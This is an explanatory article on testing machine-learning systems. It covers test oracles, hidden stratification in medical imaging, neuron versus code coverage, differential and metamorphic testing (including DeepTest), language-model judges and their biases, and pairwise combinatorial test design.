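# Testing machine-learning systems: test-case design, coverage measurement, and tests for robustness and fairness

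## What a test is when the program was learned from data

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs to find differences between what it does and what it is supposed to do. In a conventional program, people write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. In a machine-learning system, a training procedure infers the rules from examples and produces a *model*. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, attribute much of the difficulty of testing such systems to this difference. Some of the most important behaviour has no complete specification and may have no corresponding source code.

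### Test cases, test suites and test oracles

A *test case* is an input together with a rule for judging the output. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, a test case might supply 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. A *test suite* is a set of test cases that testers run and judge together. A sensible one for sorting would include an empty list, a list with repeated numbers and a list that is already in order. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable. For sorting, it can be a stored right answer or a general rule that the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers that went in. That rule works for any list, so a tester can generate a million random lists and check the output for each. If even one output is wrong, the function has a bug. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, makes the same point with a function that computes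 the next calendar date, which nobody would be happy with if it were correct for only 99% of dates.

An image classifier receives a photograph and returns "cat" or "dog", and the oracle is a label that a person has attached to the photograph. Nobody can write down a general rule, in terms of pixel values, for what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, which is why the developers turned to machine learning. The oracle therefore works only for photographs that somebody has already labelled, and it is only as good as the labelling, which can be poor. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) discusses a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Among the X-rays in which a radiologist later found degenerative joint disease, only 60% had the label "abnormal".

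### Neural networks, briefly

The classifier in this example is a *neural network*, as are most of the systems for which researchers have designed new kinds of test. A network consists of *neurons*, which are small units of arithmetic arranged in *layers*. The first layer holds the input, for instance pixel values, and the last holds the result, for instance a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Each neuron in between takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before it and computes

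activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The *weights* w₁, w₂, … set how strongly each incoming number counts, b is a constant belonging to that neuron, and f is a simple fixed function. A common f leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With that f, inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and b = 0.1, the sum is 0.9, and the neuron's output, called its *activation*, is also 0.9. If the first weight were −2, the sum would be −1.1, the activation would be zero, and the neuron would not affect the next layer for this input.

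Training sets the network's weights, which start as small random numbers. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. In most deployed systems, the weights then stay fixed until somebody retrains the network. A large network can have billions of weights, and even its developers mostly do not know what rules they encode.

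A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

### The held-out test set and what an average hides

The standard way to evaluate a model is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count how many the finished model gets right. These examples are the *held-out test set*, and the share of correct answers is the *accuracy*. Developers hold these examples out because a model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones. They normally keep a separate *validation set* for choosing between versions of the model, so that they don't use the test set for this.

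The separation between training and test data is easy to break. Kästner reproduces a demonstration with 200 examples, each described by 10,000 random numbers and given a random label, so no model can have a true accuracy above 50%. But if a programmer picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 examples before setting some aside for testing, the reported accuracy is 76%. A few of the 10,000 columns match the labels by chance, and the programmer used the test examples to choose them. A less obvious version of the mistake occurs when scans of the same patient end up in both the training and test data, since the model may then recognise the patient rather than the disease.

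Even on a clean test set, a model's average score can look good while the model fails on the cases that matter. Kästner gives the example of screening for a cancer that about 1 patient in 2,000 has. A model that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every patient who has it.

Nobody would deploy that program, but the findings of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues are more worrying because they studied serious models. One model, which detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, had an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. When the researchers scored the two groups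 separately, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who were untreated and whose lives were at risk. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easier group dominated the overall score.

The same researchers found a smaller gap in a hip-fracture detector, which caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so a detector that missed all of them and caught the rest would still have caught 94% overall.

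The obvious remedy is to score groups separately, which requires someone to identify the groups first. The records that accompany medical images often omit the distinction that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses this problem. The chest-drain labels did not exist until a radiologist added them by hand.

### A wrong output and its cause

Engineers define a *failure* as a system's departure from correct service and a *fault* as the root cause of that failure. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies this distinction to machine learning, where it is needed more than in ordinary software.

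A classifier may label a cat as a dog for several reasons, and the output is the same whichever one applies. The code may load the image in the wrong format. The training set may contain hardly any cats of that breed, or somebody may have labelled a batch of cats as dogs. A training setting may be badly chosen, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Or the photograph may be so blurred that no person could identify the animal either, in which case the error reflects a limit of the task and there may be nothing to repair.

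Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected real faults from 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions, and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. How often a fault came up depended heavily on the kind of source. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times in the public material and 5 times in the interviews. Wrong labels came up once in the public material and 12 times in the interviews, and a shortage of training data came up 14 times, all in the interviews. A likely reason is that an array of the wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, which a developer can paste into a forum, whereas with bad data the program runs normally but produces a somewhat worse model. When Humbatova and colleagues asked another 21 developers which categories of fault they had met, 95% had met faults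 in training data, a higher share than for any other category.

Faults in code can be just as hard to notice, because the program may still run. One interviewee loaded data with its axes in the wrong order and said of the program, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

Tracing a failure back to the fault that caused it is hard, even with tools built for the purpose. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared such tools on programs with known faults. On average, the tool with the best recall found 31% of the known faults, and 23% of the faults reported by the tool with the best precision were real. A test that reveals a wrong output may therefore leave developers with little idea of what to change.

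### Is one misclassified image a bug?

Suppose a classifier must be 95% accurate, and a tester finds one cat that it labels a dog. Kästner would not call this a bug, and recommends avoiding the term "model bug", because a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) keep the word "bug" in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, and define a machine-learning bug as an imperfection in the data, the learning program or the underlying software library that makes the system's actual condition differ from the required one.

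These positions are closer than they look, because the survey's definition depends on what the requirement was. A requirement of 95% accuracy applies to a set of photographs. It allows 500 mistakes in 10,000, so a mistake on one photograph cannot violate it by itself. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, give a code example of a test for this kind of requirement. It runs the model on every image in the test set, counts the matches with the labels, and passes if at least 90% match.

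So the misclassified cat is a wrong output, but it does not by itself breach the requirement. It could still breach a different one, such as a requirement that the answer stay the same when the photograph gets slightly darker. It could also be the first sign of a fault worth repairing, even in a model that scores 96%, so it is sensible to look for more cases like it.

Sources disagree about why models need this statistical treatment. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies professional testers, lists randomness first, because the same input may not always give the same output, so one cat labelled as a dog is weak evidence about the model. Kästner thinks the reason is the missing specification rather than randomness, since most trained models give the same answer each time. Kästner seems to be right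 about image classifiers. Running a misclassified photograph a hundred times would normally give the same wrong answer every time, and the 5% of errors are spread over different photographs rather than over repeated runs of the same one. Chatbots commonly pick their words partly at random, so a tester has to deal with variation between runs as well as between inputs.

Nobody can say how close a model is to being correct. Passing every test is the goal for the sorting function, but a model that gets 100% on its training data has probably memorised that data. Panichella and Liem point out that even a perfect score on the held-out test set would not guarantee the intended behaviour, because the labels are an imperfect oracle.

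### Code coverage

The standard way to find out what tests of conventional software have missed is to measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that a test suite executes, counted in lines or in branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code). Suppose that the sorting function uses a different method for lists of more than 1,000 numbers. A suite that tests only shorter lists never runs the code for that method and cannot find a mistake in it, but a coverage report will show that the code was not run. Code that the suite does run may still contain mistakes that the tests don't catch.

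Code coverage can detect very little in a neural network. The same few lines of code multiply, add and apply f whether the photograph shows a cat or a lamp post. The activations vary from one photograph to another, but code coverage does not measure them.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold for at least one test input. For most of the systems tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons above the threshold. In a further test, ten random inputs were run through each of 15 networks, which handled tasks from reading handwritten digits to detecting malicious software. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for every network, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% in a photograph classifier to 33.1% in a digit reader.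 The neuron coverage figures depend on the threshold, which Pei and colleagues set at 0.75 after rescaling some of the outputs, and a low figure does not prove that the remaining neurons contain errors. Code coverage does not depend on the threshold, but once one input has brought it to 100%, it cannot help a tester decide whether to write a second test.

Code coverage can still be used as usual on the conventional code around a model, such as code that reads files and resizes images. Even there, it would not have exposed the interviewee's misordered data, because the faulty line ran every time.

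A tester of the sorting function could check any output with one rule, use a coverage report to find missing tests, and fail the program on a single wrong answer. A tester of the classifier can do none of this, and has to find separate ways to decide whether an output is right, whether the testing has gone far enough, and whether the system has the required quality.

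## Judging an output without a known right answer

The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of deciding whether a system's output is right. It arises when nobody knows the right answer, when finding it would take too much time or money, or when many different answers would be acceptable. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) that language models make the problem worse, because a request for a summary or advice has no single right response. A tester can easily collect a million photographs or sentences, but they are not test cases until there is some way to judge the outputs.

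Testers have four main ways to judge an output when they don't know the right answer. They can ask people for labels, compare several systems' outputs on the same input, check whether one system's outputs on related inputs are consistent with each other, or have a language model grade the output.

### Human labels

A label is a good oracle if the person who supplied it knew the right answer. That is a safe assumption for most photographs of cats, but much less so for expert judgements, where experts often disagree. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa,

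κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each rate 90% of a chatbot's answers "acceptable". They would agree on 82% of the answers by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5.

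In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people rated the same 50 items. The two independent clinicians agreed moderately (κ = 0.47), and the highest agreement (κ = 0.88) was in a pair that included the study's author. Agreement was far lower in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where three annotators scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14, although all three ranked the experiment's settings in the same order. If a tester uses one such rater's scores as the oracle, some of the "failures" will depend on which rater was chosen.

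Labels also miss any mistake that the labellers themselves make.

### Differential testing

Without labels, a tester can use *differential testing*, which means running two or more systems built for the same task on the same input and looking for disagreements. To test a sorting function, a tester could ask a second programmer to write another and run both on the same random lists. If the results differ, at least one function is wrong. Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore applies this to neural networks by searching for inputs on which several networks disagree.

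Differential testing works only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes, because they can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, if two developers train classifiers on the same data, in which some cats are labelled as dogs, both classifiers may call such a cat a dog, and the test will not report an error. When the systems do disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

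Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

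Adding more models to a majority vote does not necessarily make it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

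How much a second system helps depends on both its accuracy and the overlap in errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. They both accept the same false claim at a rate of

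p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in this study. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their activations with one method, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

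### Metamorphic relations

A tester who has only one system can compare it with itself. In 1998 Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing*, which checks a rule about how a system's outputs on related inputs should fit together. The rule is a *metamorphic relation*. Zheng and colleagues, who include Chen, define it as follows. Let f be the function that the system should compute, from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. A metamorphic relation is a property that f must have over n inputs and their outputs, where n is at least 2:

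R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ.

Testers usually write a metamorphic relation as an if-then rule. If the inputs x₁, …, xₙ satisfy a given input relation, then the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) must satisfy a given output relation. The tester transforms a *source input* into a *follow-up input*, runs the system on both and compares the outputs.

A tester checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1 to many decimal places, but sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. So the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂), apart from rounding. The source input 1 gives the follow-up input 2.14159…, and a correct program returns about 0.8415 for both. If the programmer has confused radians with degrees, the program returns 0.0175 for the first input and 0.0374 for the second. These outputs violate the output relation, so the tester can detect the fault without knowing the correct sine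 of either input.

But if the program computes the sine correctly and then doubles it by mistake, it returns 1.683 both times, and the relation still holds. A program that returns zero for every input also satisfies the relation. A second relation may catch faults that the first misses, but no small, fixed set of relations will catch every fault.

The same procedure works for the cat-and-dog classifier. The follow-up input is a slightly darker copy of the photograph, and the output relation is that the label stays the same. If the classifier answers "cat" for the original and "dog" for the copy, at least one answer must be wrong, whatever the photograph shows. If it answers "dog" both times, the test passes, even if the animal is a cat. The tester can run this test on any number of unlabelled photographs.

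Some output relations require something other than equality. Adding "not" to a film review should often reverse the verdict of a program that classifies reviews, and adding a condition to a database search should never produce extra results. Fairness can be tested with an equality relation, in which changing only a loan applicant's sex should leave the decision unchanged.

A violated relation means that at least one output is wrong or that the relation does not hold for these inputs. The second possibility can be ruled out for the sine program, because the relation is a theorem, but it is a persistent problem for learned systems. A satisfied relation shows only that the outputs are consistent in this one respect.

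### Relations that are sometimes false

A tester might check a program that reads handwritten digits against the relation that rotating an image leaves the digit unchanged. This is reasonable for a rotation of 5 degrees, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. A correct program would answer "6" and then "9", violating the relation, while a program that answered "6" both times would satisfy it and be wrong. The tester can limit the angle, or require a 6 to become a 9 after a half turn, but must first think of the exception.

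Text has many more exceptions. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels", which it does. After a seemingly harmless change from "car" to "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, and the model should change its answer, because the vehicle could be a quad bike.

Whether a relation holds can also depend on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a program that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative, and that should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". This relation works for three labels, but a program that returned a score from 0 to 100 should presumably score the second sentence higher.

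According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), testers usually guess metamorphic relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them, so nobody can be sure they are valid. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because its theory provides proven relations. For instance, adding a constraint to a minimisation problem can never lower its optimal value.

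### DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used a tool called DeepTest to test self-driving software with metamorphic relations. They tested three neural networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the education company Udacity. Each network takes images from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, which the software rescales to run from −1 to 1.

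DeepTest changes images in nine ways. It can alter the brightness, by adding a constant to every pixel, or the contrast, by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can shift, scale, slant, rotate or blur the image, and it can add artificial fog or rain. Tian and colleagues tried ten settings for each change except fog and rain, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. The tool also combines changes, choosing those that raise neuron coverage.

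The simplest relation would require exactly the same steering angle before and after the change. This is too strict, because there is no single correct angle for a given stretch of road. A car can steer a little more or less sharply and stay safe, and a test for exact equality would report all these harmless differences. But too generous a tolerance would let dangerous ones through. Tian and colleagues based their tolerance on the errors that the network makes anyway on unchanged images. If the human label for image i is θ̂ᵢ and the network's output for the unchanged image is θₒᵢ, the mean squared error over n images is

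MSE = (1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)².

The network's output θₜᵢ for the changed image passes if

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where the tester chooses λ. A small λ produces more false alarms, and a large one misses more errors.

This rule compares the new angle with the human label rather than with the network's own earlier output, so DeepTest needs labelled images to start from, but the changed copies don't need new labels. The tolerance is wide. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, and if that figure is on the scale from −1 to 1, a λ of 5 lets the steering be off by almost 14 degrees before the test fails.

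A large rotation or shift can change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues added a filter for the seven simple changes. They counted violations only at settings where the network's mean squared error on the changed images stayed within a margin ε of its error on the originals. The filter removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real errors. If a network steers badly on nearly all images brightened by a given amount, its average error at that setting rises, and the filter excludes the setting.

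With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, combined changes for 820, rain for 741 and the simple changes for 330. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the errors in artificial fog, or about two thirds of all the errors reported. The total also depends heavily on λ. From the published counts, it would be 39,690 with λ = 1 and 3,464 with λ = 10. The total is therefore a poor measure of how bad the networks were, but it shows that the method can find many errors.

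Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and found 130 false alarms, about 2%, though they call this check subjective and approximate. They also retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones.

### Metamorphic tests of language models

The largest study of this kind is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. Some add typing errors, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text, and require the same answer, while others negate a sentence and require a different answer. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models, with tasks such as answering questions about a passage and judging the sentiment of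 a sentence.

The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one relation that allowed a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a model could hardly be expected to read correctly. Comparing the outputs also caused false alarms. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and both are right. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the tool used in the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

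Cho and colleagues used texts that already had labels, so they could also count the errors that the relations missed. The model's answer to the source input was wrong but the relation still held in about 27% of tests, while in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations caught little more than a quarter of the wrong source answers. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the source answer was right. Many of these failures probably came from errors on the follow-up input, which the existing labels could not have revealed, but some must be false alarms.

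Zhou and colleagues reduced the false alarms by taking their relations from formal logic. One relation rewrites "All birds can fly" as the logically equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Their program makes the change in a logical formula, and a language model then translates the formula into English. Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 3,091 pairs of reasoning problems, and the models violated the relations in 21% to 29% of pairs. Reordering or repeating the premises caused the fewest violations, 16% on average. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols led to a violation rate of 33%, which suggests that the models relied partly on the words' meanings and not only on the logic.

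To estimate the false-alarm rate, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen 360 of the violations. It flagged 54 as doubtful, and people who checked those found 5 false alarms, or 1.4% of the 360. This is far below the 38% that Cho and colleagues found, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because nobody checked the other 306 violations by hand. Better relations did not solve the problem of consistent errors either. In 10% to 29% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt, both answers were wrong but still satisfied the relation.

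### A language model as the judge

Metamorphic relations are of limited use for judging whether a summary is accurate or advice is sensible. Testers now commonly have another language model grade such outputs or pick the better of two. This assumes that the judge can recognise a bad answer and does not make the same mistakes as the system under test.

When the criteria are clear, model judges can agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests factual recall, the judge GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same verdict as human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, with a κ between 0.82 and 0.88. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 to 0.84 between model judges and people on three kinds of score, within the range of agreement among its five human experts.

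Model judges have done worse when grading requires professional expertise. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared model judges with medical specialists who rated the same answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.07 for a panel of models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians.

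A judge's measured agreement with people or answer keys also depends on the benchmark and the statistic. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with their built-in reasoning switched off. On questions with objectively correct answers, the judges matched 65% to 96% of the labels. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, they matched 79% to 85% of the choices, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Agreement by chance, the paper's explanation for this gap, cannot fully account for it, because with the paper's assumed chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a κ of nearly 0.8. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, and κ probably includes them, so part of the gap may come from judges picking a winner in those pairs.

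Features unrelated to quality can also sway judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Some judges favored answers padded to make them longer, while another favored the unpadded ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length, but they compared ordinary answers of different lengths rather than padded copies, so both results can be true. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text were more sensitive to padding than to the order of the answers.

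Errors that a judge shares with the system under test are harder to deal with than a bias toward bullet points. If the judge makes the same mistake as the system, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it mistakes for a wrong one.

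A tester can also check a judge with metamorphic relations. For example, swapping the order of two answers should not change which one wins. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Running Qwen again on the same pairs would not have exposed this bias, because its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992.

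Gorbett and colleagues used a similar check to find errors that two models share. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and this can be proved without a label. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text outputs. In the remaining cases, at least one model also rejected the true claim, so its answers were wrong but did not contradict each other.

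## Choosing test inputs from requirements

A tester who can judge outputs still has to decide which inputs to run. A thousand correctly labelled photographs of sunny roads may include no fog and no children. Testers of conventional software derive a short list of inputs from the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a draft specification from two international standards bodies, says testers can use the same techniques on AI systems. Some of these techniques are less effective on trained models.

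### From intended use to operating domain

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents each step from purpose to test scenarios for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its purpose is to help drivers on country roads by braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar detects objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision from their speed and direction. If that time is less than 4 seconds, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian.

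"Brake for pedestrians" is too vague to test, so SMIRK's developers set numerical requirements. Within 80 m, the network must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%, and within 50 m it must miss no more than 7% of them. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. It must identify pedestrians regardless of their size, appearance or upright pose. The 80 m limit fits the 4-second rule, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 m in four seconds.

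These figures apply only within the *operating domain*, the set of conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Missing a pedestrian in snow would not breach SMIRK's requirements, but a car system limited to this domain would be hard to sell. The tests also need objects that should not trigger the brakes, for which SMIRK's developers used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

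Intended use also determines how much an odd case matters. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes a team at the camera maker Axis Communications that counts people in shopping malls and public squares. The team largely ignores odd cases, such as a person in a funny hat, because one missed visitor barely changes the daily total. A security system, however, needs to detect odd cases such as an intruder crawling under the camera.

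### Equivalence classes and boundary cases

An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat the same way, so a few can represent the rest. A *boundary case* is an input at or next to the edge of a class. For SMIRK's radar code, times below 4 seconds form one class and times of 4 seconds or more form another. A tester might try 2 and 10 seconds to represent the two classes, then 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 to test the boundary. If the programmer wrote "at most 4" instead of "less than 4", only the test at 4.0 would reveal the mistake.

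For the neural network, the classes come from the operating domain. SMIRK's developers chose 4 walking speeds, 7 crossing angles and 10 distances from 10 to 100 m, which makes 280 scenarios each for pedestrians crossing from the left and from the right. The pedestrian moves toward the car in another 28 scenarios and away from it in 28 more. The developers ran all 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, for a total of 4,928. The slowest walking speed is 1 m/s, although the data requirements include pedestrians who are standing still. Writing down both the requirements and the scenarios makes such a gap easy to find.

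The reasoning behind equivalence classes is weaker for a model than for ordinary code. The radar code handles every time below 4 seconds with a single comparison, so if it is right at 2 seconds, it is very probably right at 3. But the network may detect one pedestrian crossing 50 m away in clear weather and miss another in the same conditions because the second pedestrian's coat blends into the hedge. A tester therefore needs many images from each class, and the number depends on the failure rate that the requirement allows.

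Boundary values also play a different role in testing a neural network, because the network has no line of code that compares the distance with 50 m, and a pedestrian at 51 m looks only about 2% smaller than one at 50 m. Testing at 80 m is still sensible because it is the hardest distance that the accuracy requirement covers, but passing under the hardest conditions does not guarantee passing under easier ones.

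*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows that testing each change alone, and combinations of changes only at maximum strength, can miss failures. Wan and Wang tested four fairly small models that answer questions about photographs. They changed the photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. They then selected the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form, after each of the 40 single changes, and after all 25 combinations at maximum strength. Qwen2.5-VL still failed on 14% of its selected questions under at least one milder combination, and Qwen3-VL failed on 11%. One likely reason is that a stronger setting does not always add to the weaker change, and can, for example, put the typing errors in different places.

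### Combinations of conditions

A detector may work on clear nights and in daytime fog but fail on a foggy night, so testers need to cover combinations of conditions. For a more ambitious detector than SMIRK, a tester might choose five factors (light, weather, distance, movement and clothing) with three values each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A simulator can easily run them all, but testers on a track have to wait for weather such as fog.

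*Combinatorial testing* replaces the full list with a smaller set that still contains every combination of a few values at a time. In the most common version, *pairwise testing*, every pair of values from two different factors occurs in at least one test case. The five factors form 10 pairs of factors, each with 9 pairs of values, so there are 90 pairs to cover. Each case contains 10 of them. These 11 cases contain all 90:

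| Case | Light | Weather | Distance | Movement | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | 20 m | standing | bright |
| 2 | day | rain | 50 m | along the road | mixed |
| 3 | day | fog | 80 m | crossing | dark |
| 4 | dusk | clear | 50 m | crossing | dark |
| 5 | night | clear | 80 m | along the road | mixed |
| 6 | night | rain | 20 m | crossing | mixed |
| 7 | dusk | fog | 20 m | along the road | dark |
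| 8 | dusk | fog | 50 m | standing | mixed |
| 9 | night | rain | 80 m | standing | dark |
| 10 | dusk | rain | 80 m | crossing | bright |
| 11 | night | fog | 50 m | along the road | bright |

Night, for instance, occurs with clear weather in case 5, with rain in cases 6 and 9, and with fog in case 11. Mathematicians call such a table a *covering array*. It needs at least 9 rows because light and weather alone have 9 pairs of values, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 as the minimum for five factors with three values each. Eleven cases picked at random would contain about 73% of the pairs on average.

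The general measure is *t-way coverage*, the share of all valid combinations of t values that occur in a set of test inputs. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ is the set of valid combinations of t values and Dᵗ is the set of those that occur in the data D. "Valid" excludes impossible combinations, such as a pedestrian who stands still at 3 m/s. The 11 cases have a 2-way coverage of 100%. Their 3-way coverage is 110 out of 270, or 41%, and their 4-way coverage is 14%. The same formula works for a collection of recorded photographs, provided that somebody has noted the conditions in each one.

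A detector that misses pedestrians only when they wear dark clothing on a foggy night would pass all 11 cases, because each pair of these conditions occurs in some case but all three never occur together. Covering every triple takes at most 33 cases. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite a proof that this many are enough for six three-valued factors, and deleting one factor leaves a valid set for five. No value of t helps with a factor the tester left out, such as a low sun behind the pedestrian. When a case fails, the tester still has to change one value at a time to find out which part of the combination was responsible.

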